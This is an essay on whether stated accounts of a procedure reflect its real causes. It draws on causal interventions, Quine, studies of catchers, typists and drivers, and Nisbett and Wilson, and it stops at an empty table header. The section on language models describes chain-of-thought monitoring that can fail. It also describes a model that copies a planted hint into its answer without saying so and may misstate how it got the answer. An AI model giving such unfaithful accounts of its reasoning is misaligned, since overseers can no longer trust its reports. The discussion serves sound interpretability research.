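# Whether a verbal account of a procedure reflects the causes of behaviour, in people and in language models

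## What it means for an account to reflect the causes of an action

A verbal account is what an agent says or writes about how it does or did something. People give verbal accounts when they teach a skill, defend a decision or answer a question, and language models (the programs behind chat systems such as ChatGPT) now produce many of them too. Some accounts describe what produced the behaviour, while others describe a method that the agent knows but does not use, and the two can sound exactly alike. Telling them apart is an old problem in psychology and philosophy and a newer one in artificial intelligence research.

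When a guest asks a cook how she seasons her soup, she recites the recipe, which calls for one teaspoon of salt per litre. At the stove, she adds a pinch, tastes, and adds another pinch, stopping when the soup tastes right. She is not lying, since she knows the recipe and believes that she follows it. But "her method" could refer to three things that need not match. The first is the process that produces the action, in which she adds salt according to how the soup tastes. The second is the representation that supposedly guides the action. A representation is an inner or outer state that stands for something, and hers is the recipe, on a card or in memory. The third is the process that produces the account, in which she retrieves the recipe and puts it into words.

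Her soup may well contain about a teaspoon per litre every night, but watching her will not show whether the recipe affects the amount.

### Causes and interventions

Experimenters tend to mean something practical by "cause": C causes E if changing C in the right way would change E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, by the philosopher James Woodward (2023), illustrates the idea with a barometer. Falling air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so the needle predicts the storm. Turning the needle by hand brings no storm. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value that someone has set and not merely observed:

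P(storm | needle low) > P(storm), but P(storm | do(needle low)) = P(storm)

A change of this kind is an intervention, and most of the difficulty is in defining "in the right way". Woodward sets four strict conditions. The intervention alone must determine the value of the thing it changes. It must not affect the outcome by any other route, as happens when patients recover because a doctor gave them a pill and not because of what was in it. It must not be caused by anything that affects the outcome by another route, and it must leave the outcome's other causes unchanged.

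Suppose an experimenter teaches the cook a new recipe that calls for two teaspoons of salt per litre, and she learns it, but the soup comes out as before. Then the recipe was causally inert, meaning that she had one but changing it would not change how she salted the soup. If the experimenter instead fills the jar with half-strength salt and she uses twice as much, she was salting by taste. Either experiment can go wrong. If two teaspoons strikes her as absurd and she starts tasting more carefully, the new recipe has affected the soup by making her suspicious, and the result reveals little about what the old recipe did on an ordinary evening. Causal effects also depend on background circumstances, as Woodward stresses. A cook who usually salts by taste may measure by the recipe when she has a heavy cold, so a recipe that is usually inert can sometimes determine how much salt she adds.

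Under this notion of cause, an account can relate to an action in three ways. First, the account, or its content, can cause the action. A cook adds a teaspoon of salt because she remembers that amount, and she would add a different amount if she remembered a different one. Second, a single process can cause both. The taste of the soup makes her add salt and also makes her mutter "needs a bit more". The muttering closely tracks the salting, but preventing her from speaking would not change how much salt she adds. Third, the account and the action can have different causes, as when she salts by taste but recites what a teacher once told her. Her account then matches her action only to the extent that her taste happens to agree with the teacher's.

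Her muttering correctly describes why she reached for the salt, even though it did not cause her to reach for it. Whether an account causes an action and whether it describes the action's causes are different questions, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one to answer the other.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

The philosopher Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished between rules that *fit* behaviour and rules that *guide* it. He imagined two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one modelled on Latin and a streamlined one, that pick out exactly the same infinite set of correct sentences. (He admitted that the real grammars he had in mind fall a little short of this.) Boys in one Danish school learn English by the old grammar and boys in another by the new one, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit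 the speech of all the boys, because both describe it truly. Each grammar guides only the boys who learned by it, because guiding is a matter of cause and effect. Both grammars also fit the speech of native speakers, but on Quine's view neither guides them.

Arithmetic gives a smaller example. One child finds the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 7 by adding them in turn. Another multiplies 7 by 8 and halves the result. Both get 28, and they would also agree if 7 were replaced by any other positive whole number, so no list of their answers can show who used which rule. An intervention can distinguish the two rules. If both children come to believe that 7 times 8 is 54, the child who multiplies will answer 27, while the child who adds will still get 28.

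Woodward's entry contains an algebraic version of the same point. Let X be the saltiness of the soups our cook grew up with, Y the amount of salt in the recipe she remembers, and Z the amount she adds; U and V stand for everything else. Here are two theories of her cooking, which share the equation Y = aX + U:

- Z = bX + cY + V (the remembered recipe affects the salting)
- Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V (it does not)

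Substituting the shared equation into the first theory yields the second, so the two imply the same correlations among all measurable quantities. They differ only in what they predict when someone *sets* Y. If the remembered amount is raised by one unit, the first theory predicts that she will add c more units, while the second predicts no change in how much she adds.

Quine also required that a person guided by a rule know it and be able to state it. This is not enough, since the cook can state her recipe but is not guided by it. Quine and the linguist Noam Chomsky disagreed about whether it is even necessary. Chomsky held that speakers follow one particular grammar that they cannot put into words. Quine did not call this impossible, but he asked what observable difference it would make. He said that the evidence would have to go beyond which sentences people accept, perhaps to which transformations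 or inferences they are disposed to make. He was sceptical of simply asking the speakers. If nobody has said what would make one of two equivalent analyses of a sentence the real one, a speaker's answer is no easier to interpret than the question. King's *Quine and Chomsky* reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered these arguments, but disputes it.

Quine's demand for evidence seems right, whoever won the debate. But experiments can sometimes meet that demand, as they do with the two children, and it does not imply that unstated rules never guide anyone. A fielder who runs to where a ball will land behaves as if she had solved the equations of its flight, but this fit between her behaviour and the equations leaves open what guides her.

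### Faithful, plausible, complete

The standard terms for judging accounts come from machine learning research. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, built on earlier work to separate two qualities that other researchers often confused. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision. One can also call an account *complete* when it leaves out no important cause.

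Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose experiments have shown that the amount of salt the cook adds depends only on the taste of the soup and the size of the spoon next to the jar. She has never noticed that the spoon's size affects how much she adds.

- "I put in a teaspoon per litre" is plausible. It is also false, and it mentions neither cause.
- "I add more when there's a big spoon on the counter" is faithful. Few guests would believe it, and it leaves out taste.
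- "I go by the taste, the spoon and the phase of the moon" is complete. The moon makes it unfaithful, and nobody is convinced.

An explanation is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. They add that such an explanation might arise if engineers train a separate component to write justifications by imitating human ones. These justifications will tend to read well, but nothing in that training ties them to how the program made its prediction.

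People therefore cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the system well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, because sensible-looking ones would accompany correct answers, even though every highlight would misstate what the system relied on. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) makes a related distinction between the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning and its monitorability, which is roughly whether a reader can catch the behaviour they are looking for. The paper includes one study in which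 monitoring works although faithfulness remains unverified, and another in which the monitor fails although there is causal evidence relevant to faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg also regard faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. They found that many existing tests rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Quine's schoolboys are a counterexample. Such a test can show that an account fits a model's behaviour, but a rival account may fit equally well.

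### The level at which an account makes its claim

Someone adding 47 and 38 may add 7 and 8, write down 5, carry the one, and get 85. She may instead add 40 to 47 and take away 2. If she used the second method, her account is true if she says "I added the numbers" but false if she says "I carried the one", even though carrying gives the same answer and is the method she learned at school.

David Marr, who studied vision in brains and computers, generalised this in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*. He argued that the nervous system needs description at several nearly independent levels, including the nature of the computation, the algorithm that carries it out and the mechanism that runs the algorithm. A later version has three levels, which the University of Edinburgh course page *Marr's Levels of Analysis* illustrates with Marr's example of a cash register. The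 machine computes addition, which follows the usual laws (adding zero changes nothing, and order does not matter). Its algorithm adds the least significant digits first and carries whenever a sum exceeds 9. Wires and transistors run the algorithm.

An account should therefore be judged only at the level at which it makes its claim. "I added the numbers" is not wrong because it omits neurons, and "I carried the one" is not right just because the speaker added. The distinction matters because people and machines easily move from a correct statement of *what* they did to a textbook story about *how*. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, discusses one such case, a language model that adds 36 and 59 partly by a kind of table lookup. The experiment has to match the level too. Swapping the numbers shows only that the speaker added, and testing whether she carried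 requires interfering with the carrying.

### Language models and their written reasoning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the tokens into long lists of numbers and transforms these through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*. The final layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Anyone with access to the model can record the activations, but they have no labels explaining what they mean.

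A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that the model writes before its final answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a typical model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras to get 13, adds up the sides and answers 30 cm. Since each new token depends on the text so far, the written steps are available when the model comes to the answer. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) puts this as a product of probabilities. With Q for the question and its instructions, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer:

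p(C, A | Q) = p(C | Q) × p(A | Q, C)

The last factor contains both C and Q, so the model can use its written steps or ignore them and answer from the question alone. The formula holds either way, so the order of the text doesn't show whether the steps caused the answer.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested how the instruction and the chain of thought affect a model's answer. They kept the question fixed and varied either the instruction or the chain of thought. In a *causal chain*, the instruction affects the answer only through the chain of thought. In a *common cause* arrangement, the instruction affects both the chain of thought and the answer, but the chain of thought has no effect on the answer. In *full connection*, the instruction and the chain of thought both affect the answer directly, and in *isolation*, neither affects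 it.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, showed more than one of these patterns. On school word problems, scrambling the numbers in its reasoning cut its accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while planting a wrong answer in the instruction made no real difference. On the addition of long numbers, scrambling the reasoning cut accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, while planting a wrong answer cut it to 22.8%. The model is out of date, but the contrast shows that whether the reasoning causes the answer can depend on the task. The labels rest on significance tests, so "no effect" means no effect that the experiment could detect. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) extended the scheme to reasoning models, which produce a long stretch of thinking before a tidier set of steps and the answer. They judged that real behaviour is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining.

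An explanation that a user requests *after* the answer is a post hoc report, so it cannot have caused the answer. It may still be faithful, just as the cook could truthfully say over dinner that she had gone by taste. But scrambling the explanation cannot change an answer already given, so testing its faithfulness requires other evidence about what produced the answer.

Researchers also disagree about how much a faithful chain of thought must contain. Barez and colleagues define it as complete, though it need not record every internal step. In their example, someone adds the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to a question about a triangle, and the model may copy the 32 without mentioning where it came from. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to counting every such omission as unfaithfulness. A model's computation is spread over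 many numbers at once, and any account in sentences must leave most of it out, so an omission alone does not prove that the stated steps are false.

It seems better to keep the two faults separate, because they call for different evidence. An account is missing a cause if changing that cause changes the answer but the account doesn't mention it. If someone changes a cause the account does name and the answer stays the same, the claim is false. The triangle example may involve both faults. Leaving out the hint makes the account incomplete, and if the model also writes that it got 32 by adding the sides, when it copied the number, it makes a false claim.

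## Skilled action that runs on cues the performer cannot name

Many people who can run to catch a high ball cannot say how they do it, and some describe a method that would make them miss. Catching is a good test case because researchers have good evidence about which cue the runner follows and can compare it with what she says. The cue is the angle of her gaze, or how steeply she looks up at the ball.

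### Reaching a ball without knowing where it will land

Suppose someone hits a ball straight towards a fielder whose eye is level with the ball's starting point, and ignore air resistance for now. The ball leaves with horizontal speed v_x and upward speed v_y. After t seconds it has travelled v_x·t towards the fielder and is v_y·t − g·t²/2 above its starting height, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It returns to that height after T = 2·v_y/g seconds, at a distance of v_x·T.

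The tangent of the gaze angle is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. If she is standing at the landing point, that distance is v_x·(T − t). The height also equals (g·t/2)·(T − t), so the factor (T − t) cancels:

tan(gaze angle) = (g·t/2)·(T − t) / (v_x·(T − t)) = g·t / (2·v_x)

The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate until the ball arrives. A fielder standing in front of the landing point or behind it sees something else. With both launch speeds at 15 m/s and g at 9.8 m/s², the ball lands after 3.06 seconds, 45.9 m away, and three fielders would see these tangents:

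| Time | Height of ball | Distance travelled | Fielder at 45.9 m | Fielder at 55 m | Fielder at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10.1 m | 15 m | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2 s | 10.4 m | 30 m | 0.65 | 0.42 | 1.04 |
| 3 s | 0.9 m | 45 m | 0.98 | 0.09 | ball has passed overhead |

For the fielder at 55 m, the tangent rises more and more slowly and then falls, so she should run forward. For the fielder at 40 m, it rises faster and faster, and the ball will pass about 5 m above her unless she runs back. At the landing point, the angle itself rises from 18° to 33° to 44°, by less each second.

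A fielder in the wrong place can use this by running so that the tangent rises steadily. If she is running forward, she speeds up when the rise slows and eases off when it quickens. If she is running backward, she does the opposite. This works because her horizontal distance from the ball equals the ball's height above eye level divided by the tangent. If the tangent has risen steadily, it is still positive when the ball comes down to eye level. The height is then zero, so the distance is also zero and she has met the ball. This holds whatever the launch speed or air resistance, provided she can run fast enough.

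If the fielder at 55 m stands still for the first second, the tangent reaches 0.25 and is rising at 0.22 per second. If she then runs so as to hold that rate, she is at 51.8 m after two seconds and 46.3 m after three. She meets the ball at 45.9 m, still running at about 6 m/s, without ever having worked out where she would meet it.

McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, filmed six skilled ball players to see whether they run like this. A machine about 45 m away fired some 50 balls at each of them, at speeds that varied unpredictably between about 20 and 25 m/s. The fielders accelerated all the way on long runs, and sped up and then slowed down on short ones, but the acceleration of the tangent stayed close to zero. It differed reliably from zero in only three of a sample of 42 successful catches. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence by itself,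 so McLeod and Dienes also worked out what a fielder would have seen if he had run at a constant speed and missed by 2 m. The real values stayed within those limits.

The fielders were also still moving when they made the catch, unless they had only a metre or two to cover. Someone who knew where the ball would land could run there and wait. McLeod and Dienes tested this by firing balls that landed in about the same place, 8 to 10 m in front of the fielder, but stayed in the air for about four seconds instead of three. The fielder ran more slowly for the longer flights and again arrived with the ball, instead of using the extra second to get there early.

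The first results show that the rule fits the fielders' running, in Quine's sense. Because the last experiment intervened on the ball's arc, it gives some reason to think that the rule also guides them. But a higher arc changes much of what a fielder sees, not just the tangent. McLeod and Dienes also concede that fielders might know where the ball will land without using that knowledge, and that the nervous system need not compute a tangent to produce this behaviour.

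The rule goes back to Chapman, who showed in 1968 that the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises steadily for a fielder running at constant speed to meet a drag-free ball. Air resistance slows real balls, and one that McLeod and Dienes fired at 24 m/s and 64° travelled 36 m instead of about 46 m. Real fielders also don't run at constant speed. McLeod and Dienes showed that the rule still works under both conditions, because a fielder can reach the ball by keeping the tangent rising at any steady rate.

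Some researchers still think a fielder predicts the landing place from an early look at the ball. Inside Science's *Keeping Your Eyes On The Ball May Be Essential* (2014) describes an experiment in which Frank Zaal's team at the University of Groningen tracked the eyes of people running at full speed for fly balls. The runners watched the ball for 95% of its flight. The gaze rule requires this, but someone who kept revising a prediction would presumably watch the ball too.

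### What catchers say they do

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, first asked 18 people who considered themselves better than average at ball games to imagine a ball thrown from 20 m away. They asked how the participants would know whether to stay put, come forward or go back. Only one person mentioned the angle of gaze. He was a physics graduate student working from first principles, he was wrong about how catchers use the angle, and he said he had never thought of it before. Some of the others correctly credited experience but did not say what they had learned from it.

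The rest said they judged where to stand by the highest point of the ball's flight. If the ball peaked halfway between them and the thrower, they were in the right place. If it peaked closer to the thrower, they would run in, and if it peaked closer to them, they would run back.

This method would work well for a spectator at the side of the field watching a drag-free ball, but the catcher is not at the side. In the example above, the ball peaks after 1.53 seconds. For the fielder at the landing point, the tangent passes through 0.5 at that moment and rises at the same rate before and after, so she sees nothing that marks the peak. Air resistance also makes real flights lopsided, and fielders set off in the right direction before the peak. The theory therefore relies on a cue that these people do not have, which is a more serious fault than being incomplete.

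In the next experiment, Reed and colleagues explained the cue, the angle of gaze, to 24 students, using pictures and examples such as a rocket going up and a parachutist coming down. The students then described how their gaze would move as they watched five gentle throws from 8 m away: one that would fall short, three that they would catch at knee height, at eye level and high above the head, and one that would fly over them. Judges gave each description a full mark, half a mark or nothing.

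The average score was 28% for the ball caught at eye level and much higher, up to 98%, for the other throws. Most people thought their gaze would rise and then fall as they followed the eye-level ball, and a third thought it would do so symmetrically around the peak. They were about as confident of this as of everything else they said. Those who played for the university or the region did no better than those who hardly played at all. Agreement between the three judges was low (0.21, where 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages may be unreliable, but scoring alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

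Reed and colleagues suggest that people may not know what their gaze does on any of the throws, even the four out of five they report correctly. Someone who pictures the flight from the side, and assumes that her gaze follows the ball up and down, will give the right answer for a ball that falls short (up, then down) and for one that goes overhead (up all the way). She will be wrong about a ball caught at eye level, because the ball comes down while her gaze keeps going up. The flat confidence ratings fit this explanation, since a person who remembered some of the throws and guessed at another ought to feel less sure of the guess. If this explanation is right, the correct reports match the catching only by coincidence, like the cook's recital of her teacher's recipe.

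The last experiment made it as easy as possible to answer correctly. Nine students chose from seven descriptions, one of which was right: "up at a decreasing rate". Choosing first from imagination, they averaged 44% on the eye-level ball. Each then watched 20 real throws, tried to catch them while attending to the angle of gaze, and chose a description straight after each throw. The average for balls caught in front of the face was 53%, not a significant improvement. Reed and colleagues also filmed the ball and the catcher's eyes. The film showed that on each person's catch closest to eye level, the gaze had risen throughout. One of the nine said so, six said that it had gone up and then stayed constant, and two said that it had dropped sharply at the last moment.

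Those six answers are less wrong than they seem, because the rise does slow down and "constant" is not an unreasonable description of the end of it. Reed and colleagues reply that, in earlier work, people adjusted their running to changes in gaze at even steeper angles, so such changes must be detectable. But this shows only that running responds to the changes, not that the runner can notice them. The two people who reported a drop are harder to excuse, because they had just caught the ball and had been paying attention to their gaze, yet reported the opposite of what it did.

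### Two demands on the evidence

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether anyone has shown that people act on information they cannot report. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, reviewed the experiments on learning and concluded that nobody had. They set two criteria for a convincing demonstration. Under the *information criterion*, experimenters must ask about the information that actually controls the behaviour. Under the *sensitivity criterion*, their questions must be able to bring out everything relevant that the person is aware of.

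In an experiment published by Lewicki and colleagues in 1987, people pressed a button to say which quarter of a screen held a target. The trials came in groups of seven, and the positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 together determined the position on trial 7. Over 4,608 groups, people became faster on the seventh trial, and they slowed down when the rules changed, yet none could state a rule. Shanks and St. John point out that nobody needed a whole rule to get faster. When the target on trial 6 was in one particular quarter, two of the quarters were twice as likely as the other two to hold the target on trial 7. A person who had noticed only this would speed up and could say what she had noticed, but she would still have counted as unaware because the experimenters asked for the complete sequence. The experimenters also questioned people without the screen, the keys and the rhythm of responding,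 any of which might have helped them remember.

Catching does better on the information criterion, though not perfectly. Reed and colleagues say that the gaze rule accounts for 99% of the variance in the data and is the only theory available for balls coming straight at the catcher. Even so, a runner might be responding to some other quantity that changes along with the gaze angle, and be well aware of it. They reply that any such quantity would have to track the angle so closely that a person who was aware of it could work out what her gaze had done when asked. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because someone can feel her head tipping back and still describe the movement badly. The third experiment also can't show that gaze controls running, because nobody could move more than a metre, and when a ball arrives at the eye of someone nearly stationary, her gaze angle rises at a slowing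 rate whatever rule she follows. The evidence for that control comes from other catchers in other studies.

The three experiments test sensitivity unusually thoroughly, and they show that the demand for it was reasonable. The average rose from 28% when people described the eye-level throw from imagination to 53% when they picked a description just after a catch, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The questions may therefore have caused some of the ignorance in the earlier experiment. But poor questioning explains why people stay silent or hedge much better than it explains why they confidently say something false.

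Shanks and St. John argued that speakers cannot state the grammar they use because it may exist only as strengths of connection between nerve cells, which nobody could be expected to report. Reed and colleagues accept that the same may be true of the catching rule. They cite a simulated neural network by McLeod and Maass that, after about 50 rounds of selection, ran so that its gaze angle rose at a decreasing rate, although it contained no statement of the rule. But they argue that catchers could in principle report the cue, since anyone can tell whether she is looking further up or further down, and that they mostly do not.

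The false belief that a catcher's gaze rises to a peak and then falls seems a stronger result than any of the percentages. A catcher who ran so that her gaze did this would never reach the ball, yet people who hold the belief catch balls all the time, so it cannot be guiding their running.

### Typing and changing lanes

Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard*, found that skilled typists' knowledge of the key layout is incomplete and inaccurate. They placed 57% of the keys correctly on a blank keyboard and 79% when asked about one key at a time, while their accuracy in normal typing was 94%. Vanderbilt University (2013) reports that the team also trained people on the unfamiliar Dvorak keyboard. Once reasonably proficient, they could place only 17 letters on average, a result similar to that for QWERTY, which suggests that typists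 do not simply forget a layout they once knew. Gordon Logan, who supervised the work, recalled having to memorise the keyboard in typing class as a boy, but people now pick it up by trial and error and may never learn the locations in a form they can state.

The rise from 57% to 79% again illustrates the sensitivity criterion, as does a result in *Do you know where your fingers have been* (Liu, Crump and Logan, 2010). Typists who judged the direction from one key to another while imagining the keyboard made larger errors and took longer than typists who typed the two letters first. Typing may have given the second group access to what they knew, but it may also have let them observe their own fingers, as an onlooker could.

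Typing meets the information criterion less clearly than catching does. A typist's fingers might depend on a stored movement for each letter rather than on anything like a picture of the keyboard. If so, asking typists to fill in a blank keyboard tests knowledge they don't use when typing, and a poor score is weak evidence that they are unaware of what controls their fingers.

Drivers can give an account of steering through movement instead of words. To change lanes, a driver turns the wheel towards the new lane and then turns it about as far the other way to straighten the car. In 2002 Wallis, Chatziastros and Bülthoff asked drivers in a simulator to change lanes without seeing the road. Xu (2016) recounts in *Sensorimotor Basis of Motor Vehicle Control* that the drivers made the first turn but left out the second, which would have taken them off the road. Later studies measured this with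 the "return ratio", the share of the initial change in heading that the driver undoes. The ratio is 1 if the car swings 10° to the right and comes back to straight ahead, and 0 if it stays at 10°.

These drivers had made the return turn every time they changed lanes, but apparently did not know it was part of the manoeuvre. When the same group later asked people to act out the steering for a lane change and for a corner, the two movements were remarkably alike. Drivers who had to swerve round an obstacle without vision made a similar mistake and left out the last of the three turns required. One interpretation is that people think the wheel slides the car sideways, when it actually changes the direction the car points. The mistake does no harm on ordinary roads, because seeing the road prompts drivers to make the missing turn. However, Xu and Wallis (2018) found in *When flow is not enough*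 that the error persisted when drivers saw only a flow field, the streaming pattern of visual motion that forward movement produces.

The effect has clear limits. In Godthelp's *Precognitive control* (1985), drivers in a simulator lost sight of the road for one second during the opening turn. Xu describes their performance as comparable to driving with full vision, but objects that they saw the road again immediately afterwards and could learn from the result. Wallis's drivers also learned within a few trials when they saw where they had ended up. A more serious limit comes from Xu's own experiments, in which drivers who omitted the return turn in a simulator changed lanes accurately without vision in a real car, then made the error again back in the simulator. The forces they felt in the car seem to have prompted the return turn. In a small pilot with nine people driving backwards at 8 km/h,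 the average return ratio without vision was 0.75, with individual scores from 0.17 to 1.43. So the error occurs when people drive forwards with no sight of the road and little or no feel of the car, not whenever they change lanes without vision.

### When people can state their aim

In other tasks, what people say about their movements is informative, and researchers use it as a measurement. Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry (2014) devised one such task, which *Individual differences in explicit and implicit visuomotor learning and working memory capacity* repeated. A person moves her hidden finger to bring a cursor to a target on a screen. After some practice, the experimenters rotate the cursor's path by 45°, so a movement straight at the target sends the cursor to one side. Before each reach, numbers appear 5° apart in an arc around the target, and she says which number she will aim for.

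The stated aim and the movement are both angles, so researchers can subtract the aim from the movement. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* did this with 12 people who practised for an hour a day over five days. By the end of the first day, they were correcting for the rotation almost perfectly, by 44.8° on average. Of this, 28.1° was in the aim they reported and 16.7° was not. On the fifth day, the figures were 30.7° and 13.9°.

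Subtraction alone does not show that the aim causes anything. It attributes whatever the report leaves out, including any errors in the report, to the unreported process. Better evidence that the aim affects the movement comes from an earlier experiment by Mazzoni and Krakauer, which changed the aim directly. They told people about the rotation and instructed them to aim 45° to the other side, at a neighbouring target. *Understanding implicit and explicit sensorimotor learning through neural dynamics* reports that this immediately reduced errors to nearly zero.

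As people kept using the correct strategy, their errors grew, because another process was also adjusting the hand to the rotation and adding its correction to their deliberate one. This drift was as large as in a control group that learned without any strategy. A person in this experiment could truthfully say what she was aiming at, but her account would be incomplete, and she could be puzzled about why she kept missing.

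Asking people to report their aim can also change it. *Distinct patterns of connectivity with the motor cortex reflect different components* asked its questions at the end of the task, after 160 learning trials, to avoid drawing people's attention to the rotation and biasing what they learned. People's reports may also leave out part of their aim. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* looked for an unreported influence on the choice of direction itself. It delayed the feedback by 1.5 seconds, which almost abolishes the usual drift, and introduced the rotation half a degree at a time so that people would find it hard to settle on a strategy. It concludes that some aiming is implicit too.

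Results like these have encouraged philosophers who think that skill involves more statable knowledge than the catching experiments suggest. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* argues that being skilled at something depends on knowing facts about it, contrary to the common view. This position can be reconciled with the catching experiments. Catchers could hardly begin without knowing some facts, for instance that they have to watch the ball and get to where it comes down, but this doesn't require them to know which feature of the ball's path makes them speed up.

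In the rotation task, a person reports an aim she has just chosen, before she acts on it, and an experimenter can give her a different aim and watch her hand follow. The catcher reports on a cue that guides her running all the way to the ball, which she learned to use as a child and never had to choose. If researchers asked people in the rotation task to explain the other 16.7°, they would be asking the kind of question that the catchers got wrong.

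## How people produce explanations of their own behaviour

Most of the catchers who described a method they could not have been using described the same one, in which the ball peaks halfway. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, proposed an explanation that would account for this agreement. They argued that a person asked why she did something works out what would normally make someone act that way and reports that, rather than looking back at what went on in her mind.

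In their account, something in the situation affects what a person does. She may know that it was there, and she knows what she did, but she cannot observe the process that connects the two. When someone asks her why she did it, a few possible causes come to mind. She judges how plausible each one is and gives the most plausible as her reason, which feels to her like remembering.

Her judgement of what is plausible comes from a theory about causes. The theory may be an explicit rule (drivers stop because the light changes) or a belief that everyone around her shares (flowers make people happy). It may also come from her own experience, as with a golfer who has noticed that bad rounds make him grouchy. If she has no theory, she may pick a cause that resembles the effect. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people go wrong when they apply a reasonable theory to a case it doesn't fit. They don't claim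 that these theories are usually false, and when a theory does fit, the person's account is correct. Their example is a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect that he asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked only that his six worst enemies weren't there.

### Cords, stockings and detergent

Some evidence about how people explain their own behaviour comes from an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both, and asked people to tie the ends together. They easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and each time Maier asked for another. Most people did not think of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it. After someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion. The person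 then typically found the answer within 45 seconds. When Maier asked where the idea came from, people said that it had just dawned on them or that nothing else was left to try. One participant, a psychology professor, reported picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

Maier also showed some people a useless hint before the useful one. He twirled a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help people solve the problem. All of these people credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had played any part. Seeing a twirling weight seems likely to make someone think of tying a weight to a cord, so the result shows that people can report a plausible false cause instead of the true one. It also gives some reason to suspect that the people who saw only the useful hint, and mentioned it, were guessing,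 but it doesn't prove it.

Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may habitually hold off choosing the first things they see.

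In another study, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs. Eight of the pairs were cues, meant to make particular answers more likely in a later task. "Ocean–moon", for instance, was meant to prompt the answer "Tide" when students were asked to name a detergent. On average, the cues raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as the reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them, but these reports did not match the cues' actual effects. For some cues nobody reported an influence, while for another, 2.44 times as many students reported one as had probably been influenced.

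The students' reasons may have been better than this suggests. If 10 people in 100 say "Tide" without the cue and 20 say it with the cue, about half of the cued people who said "Tide" would have said it anyway. "My mother uses Tide" may be the right explanation for them. For the other half, it may be true but incomplete, if they needed both the mother's detergent and the ocean cue to think of the word. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their cues may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, so people could have been right to name something else as more important. But anyone in the second half who denied that the word pairs had any effect was wrong.

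People also report influences that did not occur. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

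Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about themselves. They add that they were bad at choosing them, since most of the factors they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did influence people. This makes their selection bias less serious, but their studies still cannot show how often people are wrong about themselves in ordinary life.

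### What outsiders can guess

To test what people's own reports add, Nisbett and Wilson used an observer control, a comparison group that explains or predicts someone's behaviour from outside. They described the word-pair study to people who had not taken part and asked how likely each cue was to prompt each answer. The outsiders' judgements correlated positively with the students' reports about themselves, but both the judgements and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the cues' real effects.

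The most detailed comparison comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five facts independently: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged the applicant on four qualities and then said how the facts had affected each judgement. Observers who had not seen a file answered questions such as how much a person's good looks would affect how much they liked her. The numbers below are correlations, which are 1 when two lists rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when unrelated and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

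| Judgement | Readers' reports and real effects | Observers' predictions and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
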